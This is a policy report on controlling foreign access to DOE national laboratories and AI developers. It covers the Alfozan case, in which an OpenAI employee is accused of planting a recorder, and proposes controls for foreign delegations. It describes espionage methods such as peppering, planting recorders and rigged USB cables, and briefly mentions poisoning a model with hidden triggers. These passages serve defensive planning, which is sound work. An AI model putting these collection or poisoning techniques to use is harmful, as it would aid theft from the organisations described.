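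In August 2026 DOE announced a broader rewrite of the directives that govern how the laboratories operate, to free scientists from what it called unnecessary barriers. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) does not mention foreign access, and Berkeley was still following Order 142.3C on August 21. Under a change that took effect on September 1, Berkeley must submit a request to DOE before a visitor from a non-sensitive country arrives, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The lab told hosts to allow about 21 days for the paperwork.

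### Provisions for official delegations

Under the order, senior foreign officials face looser rules than scientists, but only at DOE headquarters. The energy secretary and other senior officials can receive representatives of foreign governments there for "high-level protocol" visits of no more than one day. These hosts can ask to suspend the usual advance reviews, as long as staff follow a security plan written for such visits. Staff must record the visitors' names within one working day of the visit.

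This makes sense for a minister who comes to headquarters to discuss energy policy. It makes less sense for the technical advisers who might come with him, since DOE may not have checked them beforehand. By contrast, the order requires a journalist from a sensitive country to pass a full review before entering the same building.

A delegation that wants to see a laboratory cannot use the protocol rule. If it comes from a country of risk and wants access to restricted technology, an under secretary can give one approval for a category of requests, such as those made under an agreement between governments. These broad approvals are meant to keep the enhanced review from blocking work the government already wants. Each member would still need an indices check and, at the weapons sites, a separate waiver of the ban.

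DOE also exempts information that partners in formal international research projects have agreed to share. For example, foreign partners in a neutrino experiment can read its technical specifications without a separate access request, but they still go through the normal procedures to visit the site.

The order does not apply to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the law on weapons sites also allows, whatever the inspector's nationality. The exemption covers only the inspections, so an inspector who came back for a seminar would presumably need approval like anyone else. Visits under the Mutual Defense Agreement, through which the United States and Britain share nuclear weapons information, are also exempt and have their own arrangements.

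Under these rules, the Chinese delegation of 1994 could have met the energy secretary in Washington with little advance checking, but each of its six members would have needed a waiver to tour Los Alamos, with 30 days' notice to Congress.

### The February 2025 hearing

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources heard arguments for extending the weapons-site ban before it took effect. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted 17 to 0 in 2024 for a ban, with waivers, at all the laboratories, but Congress left it out of the defence law. Lee blamed the energy committee's previous chairman for the omission.

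DOE's rules allowed visits from China if an official signed off. Dabbar argued that the "default should be no", with waivers for visits that were worth the risk. Officials who wanted to admit a visitor would then have to make the case, rather than officials who had doubts. He also said that DOE had found people at a laboratory doing "joint nuclear weapons work" with China, but he gave no details, so it is unclear what the work was or whether it was connected to a visit.

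Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post to Dabbar's under President Biden, agreed that the threat from China had grown but worried that a ban would cover research that scientists were going to publish anyway. She also pointed out that 88 percent of Chinese graduates of American universities are still in the country after five years, and 81 percent after ten. Although those figures describe graduates rather than laboratory visitors, they matter to a laboratory that hires young researchers on temporary visas and hopes to keep them.

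Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, gave the best answer to the argument from open science. Published papers leave out much of what makes research expensive, including practical know-how and failed methods, and she said this was often what people stole. A visitor who works beside a scientist for a year can learn these things even if every result is later published. But Puglisi did not support a blanket ban, and said that either "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would help China. She proposed a national centre to collect public information on foreign institutions, and a fast lane for researchers who agreed to clear rules.

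Cotton's main complaint was that the exchange ran in only one direction. He suggested that no American scientists visited equivalent sites in China or Russia. Senator Jim Risch said he had never met anyone who had set foot in a Chinese laboratory, and Richmond replied that she had visited some in 2010. Puglisi added that China was also restricting access to its data and academic papers. The imbalance is probably real, but it does not show that the United States loses by admitting Chinese scientists, because the country benefits from any useful work they do in its laboratories, whether or not China admits Americans to its own.

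Cotton believed that a visitor refused by one laboratory could simply apply to another. Dabbar recalled that a Chinese national had used a job at a DOE laboratory to move to important quantum research at another federal agency, and that DOE had to warn officials there about him. The central database should help other DOE laboratories notice an earlier refusal, although each still makes its own decision.

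Senator Angus King showed the most interest in a ban's drawbacks, asking Dabbar whether excluding all Chinese researchers would lose the country "good scientific breakthroughs". Dabbar replied that waivers would leave enough flexibility. Whether they would depends on how many DOE grants and how quickly, since a good researcher with another offer may not wait two months for an answer. Nobody at the hearing estimated what the country would lose.

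Senator Bill Cassidy raised an older example, evidently the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who lost his American security clearance in 1950 and went on to lead China's missile programme. Cassidy asked how officials could tell a disloyal scientist from one who leaves because he has no opportunity to work. Richmond described the information DOE collects on applicants, but officials are unlikely to be able to make that distinction reliably from any questionnaire.

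Democrats also argued that the government was creating risks of its own. DOE had laid off about 1,800 employees the week before, some with high-level clearances. Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, said money trouble was probably the leading sign that someone might be open to recruitment. Richmond told him she had recently been offered $40,000 for an hour's work in China. A ban on visitors would not stop former staff from receiving such offers.

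### The GATE Act and the senators' letters

Cotton, Lee and four other Republicans introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, or GATE Act, in March 2025. It would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, unless they were permanent US residents. The ban would apply from the day the bill became law and would cover remote access as well as visits. Laboratories would have to end access for people who already had approval.

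The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) would let the energy secretary grant a waiver if the benefits to the United States outweighed the security and economic risks. The secretary would first have to consult DOE's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official, and DOE would have to notify six congressional committees within 30 days after issuing the waiver. At the weapons sites, the secretary must notify Congress 30 days before the visitor enters. The GATE Act's waiver would therefore be quicker, and a laboratory could use it to admit someone for scientific reasons alone.

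The bill has no explicit exemption for nuclear inspections or nonproliferation exchanges. If Congress passed it as written, DOE might need a waiver to admit a Russian inspector whom the weapons-site law already allows in.

In January 2026, Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to act against Chinese nationals at the laboratories, who they believed were compromising American AI research (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). MeriTalk's article on the letter mentions that the FBI had opened several investigations into Chinese espionage linked to the laboratories, but does not give their outcomes.

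In their June letter, Cotton and Lee asked Wright whether DOE would cap Chinese participation in unclassified research and how it would reduce remote access. They also asked how DOE accounted for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said obliges every Chinese citizen to help Chinese intelligence on demand, wherever that person lives. The law is a good reason not to rely on a visitor's honesty, since an honest scientist may have little choice if officials question him in China. But the law's existence doesn't show how often this happens. The senators' concern is also hard to reconcile with the GATE Act, which would let Chinese citizens with green cards stay even though the law, as the senators describe it, applies to them too.

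A better justification for the exemption is that permanent residents have usually committed to living in the United States. The bill would most affect people who have not yet had the chance to do so, such as postdoctoral researchers on temporary visas. They include some of the scientists most likely to take their expertise back to China and many of those the laboratories most want to keep.

Supporters did not get the bipartisan agreement they expected after the Intelligence Committee's unanimous vote. All six original Senate sponsors were Republicans, and in June 2026 the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) accused Democrats on the energy committee of blocking the bill. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13, 2026, and AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) listed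 no co-sponsors later that month.

Representative Austin Scott proposed a harsher approach in June in an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would bar DOE from spending money on any laboratory that let a visitor from a country of concern into its non-public areas. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains no waiver, but it exempts the laboratories' own employees. A laboratory could therefore employ a Chinese physicist, but would lose its DOE funding if it let a visiting one give a seminar in a non-public area.

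Similar limits are spreading to research outside the laboratories. Richmond told the hearing that DOE now reviews grant applicants' foreign ties and the sensitivity of their research before funding them. As an example of what could go wrong without such checks, Dabbar said DOE had funded a university project on protecting the electric grid from cyberattack in which every lead researcher was a Chinese national. DOE stopped the project when officials found out.

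Another House amendment to the defence bill would have the whole government check research for the involvement of foreign adversaries, including co-authorship, shared laboratories and shared data, according to *Washington Update*, NAICU's newsletter for private colleges. This would reach much further than the GATE Act, because two scientists can write a paper together without visiting each other.

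The House passed its defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, as the Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* reported. The Senate had its own version to consider, and ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) predicted that the two chambers would not vote on a compromise until after the November elections.

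## 2025 to 2026: foreign delegations and espionage at AI developers and government AI institutes

The access rules that Congress and DOE have written apply only to DOE's own sites. Companies that train frontier AI models decide whom to invite, subject to export controls and other general laws. In October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, received a delegation from a Beijing-based AI safety group, in a visit that involved no alleged wrongdoing. The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, over a recording device in an executive conference room.

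### Concordia AI at OpenAI's headquarters

Concordia AI studies AI safety in China and explains Chinese policy and research to foreign readers. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell 2026) summarizes Politico's November 18 report on the group's trip to the United States. The delegation briefed OpenAI employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

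Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

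American weapons scientists had a similar motive for their exchanges with China's weapons academy. The academy built warheads, whereas Concordia mainly observes and evaluates other organizations' AI models. OpenAI's staff therefore heard about Chinese developers second-hand, from visitors who had less use for a technical secret than a rival company's engineers would.

Much of what Concordia knows is already public. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers Chinese regulation and company practice, and it runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. OpenAI's employees could have read all this without the visit, so its main benefit was probably the chance to ask questions. China and the United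 States were also in official contact at the time. They had launched a dialogue on AI in May, and their presidents met in the autumn.

Little is known about the access the visitors had. The public account places them at the headquarters and describes a briefing in which they did most of the talking. It mentions no tour and no access to models, computers or unreleased research. It does not describe what checks OpenAI made beforehand, which rooms it used, or whether anyone escorted the visitors. A Chinese national making an equally short visit to a DOE laboratory would have needed a completed indices check first.

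Both sides learn something from even a harmless briefing. Ng could afterward tell a reporter what American researchers were curious about. That was part of the purpose here, since two groups can hardly discuss a mutual slowdown without learning whether the other is interested.

The visit caused no visible political trouble at first, and Maxwell reported no criticism of it from officials or members of Congress. Two Republican lawmakers, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had reportedly begun an investigation, but it concerned American companies' use of Chinese AI models rather than the visit. The Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose such use.

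That quiet response is a little surprising given the politics of the time. The United States and nine allies had just signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. According to a senators' letter quoted by Fortune (2026), a Commerce Department export-control directive had forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide in June. Senators were also demanding that DOE justify the presence of Chinese nationals at its laboratories. They may have been less interested in a private company's visitors, or may not yet have turned to the subject.

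### Chinese companies turn down American visitors

Chinese hosts have been wary too. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip to China. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, quoted observers who saw the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The advisers came at a bad time, because the United States was accusing Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of improperly using Anthropic's models.

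The refusal may have had reasons other than a fear of spying. Advisers to Congress can recommend sanctions and export controls, so a company has reason to avoid meeting them even if it is sure they will learn nothing technical. A meeting might also have annoyed the Chinese government. China's chief arms control diplomat missed the 1999 meeting at Sandia for political reasons too.

The July refusal and OpenAI's reception of Concordia are also too different to show that only the Americans are open. Concordia is a safety group offering a briefing, while the congressional advisers were working for a foreign legislature. A fairer comparison would be a delegation from China's legislature asking to visit OpenAI. Still, the refusal had disadvantages for both countries. The advisers presumably returned with less first-hand knowledge of the companies that American policy is aimed at, and the companies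 lost a chance to answer the accusations against them.

### Government AI institutes

A foreign delegation may also want to meet the government officials who test AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The ban at nuclear weapons sites and DOE's 2026 access order do not apply to the center, and the GATE Act would not either. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and is subject to British rules.

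International contact is part of the job at both institutes. In November 2024 the US government hosted an international network of such institutes in San Francisco for its first meeting. The network's members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Membership gives officials from these countries a regular reason to meet the American testers. Concordia is not a member, and Maxwell's account of its trip includes no visit to a government AI institute.

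Differences in rules between agencies can leave gaps, as in Dabbar's example of the Chinese national who moved from a DOE laboratory to another agency. An AI institute that receives foreign researchers would benefit from knowing what other agencies have learned about them.

### The recorder behind the television

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI employee, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. He has pleaded not guilty. His career would not obviously have worried a recruiter. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked at Meta for five years. He joined OpenAI in 2025 and described himself as an engineering lead.

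OpenAI has a technical surveillance countermeasures team that looks for hidden microphones and similar devices. On September 30 the team swept the conference room and found a recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of the television, concealed by a small piece of toilet paper. OpenAI called the FBI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage, gives the alleged installation date as around September 28.

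The FBI said OpenAI executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A spy might learn more from an hour of these conversations than from many documents, because executives say which projects are working and which they are about to drop.

Investigators described three main pieces of evidence against Alfozan, apart from the recorder itself:

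- From September 24 to 30, he allegedly used his wife's account with a chatbot to ask how to build a continuous recorder, listen live, start recording when someone spoke, and encrypt the memory card.
- He allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars, and where executives met each other and outside partners.
- On October 5, a security camera filmed him looking behind the television, from which the recorder had already gone. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room containing his wallet, his identification and a similar device.

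The second of these shows that an insider can endanger visitors. Anyone who bugs the rooms where a company meets outside partners will also record the partners. A foreign delegation has to rely on its host to search the room for bugs.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said its encryption and data transfer were designed to evade detection. Other details suggest something closer to a home-made gadget. The device in the FBI's photograph carried the name of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists, and the alleged research involved asking a chatbot for instructions. The hardware does not establish who, if anyone, was behind the device. A professional intelligence service would probably supply better equipment and advice, but it might also prefer parts that anyone can buy.

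### How OpenAI handled its suspect

The case revealed some of OpenAI's defences. Besides the sweep team and the cameras, the company said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI and fired him on October 9, the day of his arrest.

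Even so, he entered the conference room again five days after the sweep. Forlini called this a continued breakdown in security. That may be right, but the published chronology does not include the date OpenAI restricted his access to the office. The company may have failed to keep him out, may not yet have identified him, or may have left the room open so that the culprit would return and the camera would record him.

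The FBI had faced the same choice with Wen Ho Lee, who kept his access and went on copying secret data. OpenAI and the FBI moved much faster, taking nine days from finding the recorder to making an arrest, and the recorder was gone when Alfozan allegedly returned for it. Whether or not anyone planned it, the October 5 footage probably helps prosecutors more than locking him out would have.

Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak when the arrest became public. OpenAI also said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. Its statement did not address whether anyone had obtained microphone recordings of the executives.

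### The charge and the alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes it as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. This wording covers attempts, so the case need not depend on whether the recorder captured anything. The wording does not mention a foreign government. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

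Officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a national security matter. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why the United States had to win the race for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The US attorney in San Francisco spoke of people who tried to steal American technology. Prosecutors were less sure of the motive in a later court filing, writing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

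The same filing alleged that Alfozan was often in contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Recruitment is not espionage, and it wasn't for most of the Los Alamos scientists who took jobs in China. Prosecutors could cite the contact as a possible motive, since inside information might make a recruit more valuable, but it doesn't show that the royal asked for any.

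Prosecutors also pointed to the family's travel. Alfozan had planned to fly from San Francisco to Riyadh through Istanbul on October 12 with his wife and baby son, on one-way tickets. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. The Saudi government had allegedly paid for their original tickets, and when that flight was cancelled, a Saudi military official booked them another. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that the new tickets were business class.

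Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, said the military official was the brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she had left because of a visa problem. The defence also said she planned to return to support her husband. A relative could well buy tickets for a woman whose husband had just gone to jail. That does not explain why the Saudi government would have paid for the first set of tickets, but a government payment for travel is not evidence of spying.

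The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also wrote to the court offering to cover all of Alfozan's bond. Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand "even if I set it at $10 million" and called it problematic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A bond works because the defendant, or someone close to him, loses money if he runs, so a bond paid by a foreign government would give him no financial reason to stay.

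### From detention to bond

On October 19 Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. Later that month a judge set his trial for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Rizk then filed a motion asking the court to reconsider, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Alfozan still had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" and that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarized a CNBC report.

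Tse agreed to release Alfozan on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan had to put up half of the $1 million bond, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

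The judge was deciding whether Alfozan would come back for trial, and his remark was about the evidence prosecutors had shown him. It means that, seven weeks after the arrest, the government had not persuaded him that this was a case of foreign espionage. It did not clear Alfozan of planting the recorder.

In early December, prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer answered that he was obeying every condition of his release and would not flee, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported on December 3.

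## What a visiting delegation could learn at an AI developer, and which controls would help

A foreign delegation spends much less time inside an AI company than an employee does, and its host decides what it sees. Some of what the company wants to protect is therefore fairly safe from visitors, but other information is simple enough for an employee to reveal in conversation over lunch.

### What a short visit could expose

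*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Six were not on an earlier RAND list, which dealt with model weights. Five of the six involve people or physical spaces: drawing staff into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hiding a recorder, watching from outside the building, and learning from former employees.

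An idea leaks more easily if it is simple, if many employees need it, and if it appears on screens or whiteboards. The table uses these criteria to rank six things a developer protects, from easiest to hardest to expose during a two-day visit. The order is a matter of judgement.

| What the developer protects | What a delegation could learn in two days | Value to a foreign service |
|---|---|---|
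| Building layout | Entrances, and which teams sit where, along the route it walks | Low, unless someone plans to break in or plant a device |
| Staff identities and interests | Who knows what, who likes to talk, who seems unhappy | Possibly high, but only later |
| Security practice | How guards check badges, and whether staff challenge a stranger | Low without a later attempt |
| Research plans | Which projects are going well, from a remark or a whiteboard | High for some months |
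| Training methods | A simple technique, but not a whole training system | Varies greatly |
| Model weights | Almost nothing directly | Very high |

Weights come last because the files are too large to memorize and a developer can keep them on guarded servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Those attackers would probably use the network or an insider, but a delegation could help them by finding out who runs the servers or by leaving something behind, such as a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker access. These cables cost as little as $180.

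Training methods are harder to rank. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which no visitor could pick up in conversation. But RAND's experts pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, is simple enough to leak at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. A thief who steals an idea rather than model weights still needs chips, data and engineers to produce a working model, but can use the idea to improve every model he trains afterwards.

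Staff can reveal research plans through what they leave out or dismiss. If a researcher says "we tried that and gave up," a competitor can avoid using computing power on the same approach.

Visitors can also read what is on display. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, testers who tried to capture sensitive information by looking succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. The experiments were not specific to AI developers. An attentive escort should reduce the success rate, although it is harder for an escort to see which screen a visitor is reading than where he is standing.

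### How far the comparison with weapons laboratories holds

AI developers resemble the weapons laboratories in some important ways. Much of their secret knowledge is in their employees' heads, they recruit from around the world, and the people who invite visitors usually have a reason to want them there. But they also differ in several ways, most of which make a developer's secrets harder to protect.

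The government classifies weapons information, and an employee who discloses it can be prosecuted. An AI developer's secrets are mostly trade secrets, though some of the technology is under export controls, and researchers have no official list to check whether a new training technique is sensitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers may not know which details their employer wants to protect. They include formal sensitivity labels at the third of their five security levels and above. The laboratories had a list of sensitive subjects and still missed most of the visits that involved them, so a company without a list would probably do worse.

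Developers also lack routine access to indices checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers don't have the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Defence contractors are in a better position because DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees their security, asks them to submit visitors' names before a foreign visit.

AI companies have hired people with intelligence backgrounds. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These people know how spies work, but they can no longer search their old agencies' files.

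Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals is lower. Still, a developer that treated every foreigner as a suspect would suspect many of its best people. If it copied DOE's limits on hosts from countries of risk, it might also lose the hosts best able to understand what visitors say to each other.

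Many AI ideas lose their value much faster than nuclear weapons secrets do. The W-88 warhead information that China obtained in the 1980s was still sensitive in 1999. In AI, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some ideas give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, though others last for years. A developer can therefore protect a good deal by waiting, which Los Alamos could not do with its warhead designs. For example, the developer can show visitors only models it has already released, or postpone a visit until after a launch.

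But if secrets go out of date quickly, a foreign service that wants to keep up needs a steady source, which makes a friendly contact inside the company more valuable than a single overheard remark.

It is also unclear how badly foreign governments want to steal American AI. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that Chinese incentives were mixed, though China was actively seeking expertise, hardware and models. A stolen model could contain hidden triggers, which is one reason for a thief to be cautious. Lohn mentioned research in which just 250 documents were enough to plant one. An idea picked up in conversation doesn't carry this danger, because the thief can test it in his own model.

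### What a background check would catch

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 foreign visitors, 10 of whom are collecting information for a foreign service. A background check flags 30 percent of the collectors and 2 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

If the developer checks everyone, it catches 3 collectors, misses 7 and wrongly flags about 20 innocent people. Refusing everyone who is flagged would turn away nearly seven innocent visitors for each collector. A clean result also means little, because 0.7 percent of the 977 visitors who pass are collectors, compared with 1 percent of all visitors before the check.

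The table shows the average result if the developer checks only 5 percent of its visitors, about the rate GAO found at Los Alamos and Sandia in 1997.

| Whom the developer checks | Collectors caught | Collectors missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 visitors | 3 | 7 | About 20 |
| 50 visitors at random | 0.15 | 9.85 | About 1 |
| 50 visitors, chosen well enough to include 5 collectors | 1.5 | 8.5 | About 1 |

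If the developer checked 50 of every 1,000 visitors at random, it would have to receive 6,000 to 7,000 visitors before it could expect to catch one collector. Choosing whom to check would make the same number of checks ten times as useful, but only if somebody can tell which visits are risky. Los Alamos and Sandia tried selective checks after 1994, with poor results.

The result also depends on how many collectors there are. If 100 of the 1,000 visitors were collectors, a check on everyone would flag 30 of them and 18 innocent people, so most of the people flagged would be collectors. An official delegation might also have a high share of collectors, because a government chooses its members and can include an intelligence officer.

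Checks seem less important than measures that apply to every visitor. Suppose that a well-chosen room, a ban on devices and a good staff briefing defeat half of all attempts to collect information (another invented figure). With these measures alone, 5 of the original 10 collectors would succeed, compared with 7 with checks alone and 3 or 4 with both. This supports DOE's complaint in 1997 that GAO overrated background checks, although DOE's other controls were then too weak to make up for the missing checks. It also suggests that a company that can't get an indices check at all could still stop many attempts.

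### A two-day model demonstration

Suppose ten officials from a foreign government's AI institute want to spend two days at an American developer. They want to see a new model and learn how the company tests whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their country is neither a close ally nor an adversary.

The developer should start with the agenda. The research manager who wants the visit can propose topics, but someone from security or export control should approve them, because hosts at the weapons laboratories often missed sensitive subjects. In this case, the officials could see the test results and some sample tasks, but the company would not tell them how it trained the model.

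The demonstration itself needs legal review because, under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Just Security warns that testing a model for cyber or biological weapons risks could release controlled information to the tester. The June 2026 directive that took two Anthropic models offline covered their release to any foreign person, even in the United States.

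The safest demonstration uses a released model and prompts that staff have already tried, with a log of everything the model produces. A testing institute may reasonably object that a scripted demonstration proves little. The company could let the officials send their own prompts a week ahead, so that staff can test them first.

The institute should also send its delegates' names, employers and work histories perhaps 45 days in advance, the time DOE allows for its own reviews. The developer can compare the names with sanctions lists and published papers, and ask the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation whether it knows them. The deadline has to be firm because a warning is little use after the visit. In the 1980s, DOE received a warning about a suspected agent only after the visit had taken place. DCSA (2021) warns that delegations may add a member at the last minute, which leaves little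 or no time for checks. The company should state in the invitation that it will not admit late substitutes, however senior.

One employee should be responsible for the visit. Preferably, this should not be the person who most wants it, since one laboratory host repeatedly ignored the approval rules. The company's security officer should be able to cancel the visit, a power that DOE's counterintelligence officers lack.

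A group of ten visitors needs several escorts. DCSA warns that one visitor may corner an escort to raise topics off the agenda, or slip away while the rest of a large group distracts the escort. An FBI brochure lists other warning signs, such as pretending to get lost or taking offence when someone mentions a security rule. Innocent people also get lost and take offence, so this behaviour is worth recording but does not prove bad intent.

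The meeting room should be near the entrance and away from the research teams. On the morning of the visit, someone should walk the route to look for open screens, whiteboards and stray papers, like the boxes in the laboratory hallway. Some AI companies already have suitable buildings. According to Constantin, OpenAI keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta doesn't let other employees into the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

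The company should search the room for recorders before and after the meeting, which also protects the visitors. It should keep gifts, such as a plaque from a visiting institute, in the lobby, away from sensitive conversations. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952.

Phones, laptops and smart watches should stay in lockers outside the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve device-free areas for the fourth of their five security levels, where the measures seriously disrupt daily work, but a ban in one room for two days causes very little disruption. The officials may need to call their ministry, so the schedule should include breaks. The company should provide the demonstration computer, keep it off the internal network, and refuse any USB stick with the visitors' slides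 on it. One weapons laboratory was less careful in 2008, when it let some visitors bring in their own laptops.

Everyone who will meet the delegation needs a briefing, including people who only join it for lunch. Weapons laboratory employees accidentally revealed classified information at unclassified workshops. DCSA recommends preparing standard answers to questions on sensitive topics, so that employees have something to say when refusing a polite question would be awkward, as it was for the American scientist who offered Chinese colleagues an analogy. Standard answers also help against what DCSA calls "peppering", in which visitors ask several employees the same question or keep rewording it.

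At the end of each day, the security officer should ask each employee separately what the visitors wanted to know and whether anyone suggested staying in touch. Comparing the answers may be the only way to notice peppering, in which visitors ask several employees the same question. Asking in person also avoids relying on written reports, which many laboratory hosts never filed. The company should record which employees met which visitors, because Los Alamos could not reconstruct this for the W-88 inquiry. A second round of questions six months later might reveal invitations to lecture or offers of work. Debriefing depends on employees' honesty, as Peter Lee's case showed.

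### Later approaches and the vetting of staff

The most serious objection to this plan is that the visitors may be looking for useful contacts rather than technical information. The FBI brochure warns that long visits and joint ventures let visitors "spot, assess, and befriend" employees who may help them later, knowingly or not. Two days is too short to build much of a friendship, but it is long enough to notice which employees are talkative or feel underpaid, and locking up phones does not prevent that.

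Repeated visits make the problem worse, and the FBI lists them as a warning sign. But government AI institutes meet regularly because cooperation is part of their job, so repeated visits don't distinguish a spy from a conscientious official. A developer can reduce the risk, though not remove it, if it limits how many employees attend, changes which ones attend from one visit to the next, and asks them to report any later contact with the visitors.

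A foreign service can also reach the same people at conferences, through a recruiter, or by getting one of its own people hired. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. A successful applicant could have access for years. Lohn said that China had used talent programmes and coercion to get AI researchers to move there. If relationships are the main worry, a developer should probably spend more on checking and supporting its own staff than on keeping delegations out.

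Just Security proposes vetting employees according to the harm they could do:

- Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about travel, business and personal contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

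Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposal for withstanding the most capable states, also recommend graduated vetting.

The argument for this approach is that a blanket ban on foreign staff would drive away researchers whom China and others want to hire, even though most jobs at a developer give little access to anything dangerous. Export rules on defence technology already allow some organizations to screen employees for risky foreign contacts instead of excluding them by nationality.

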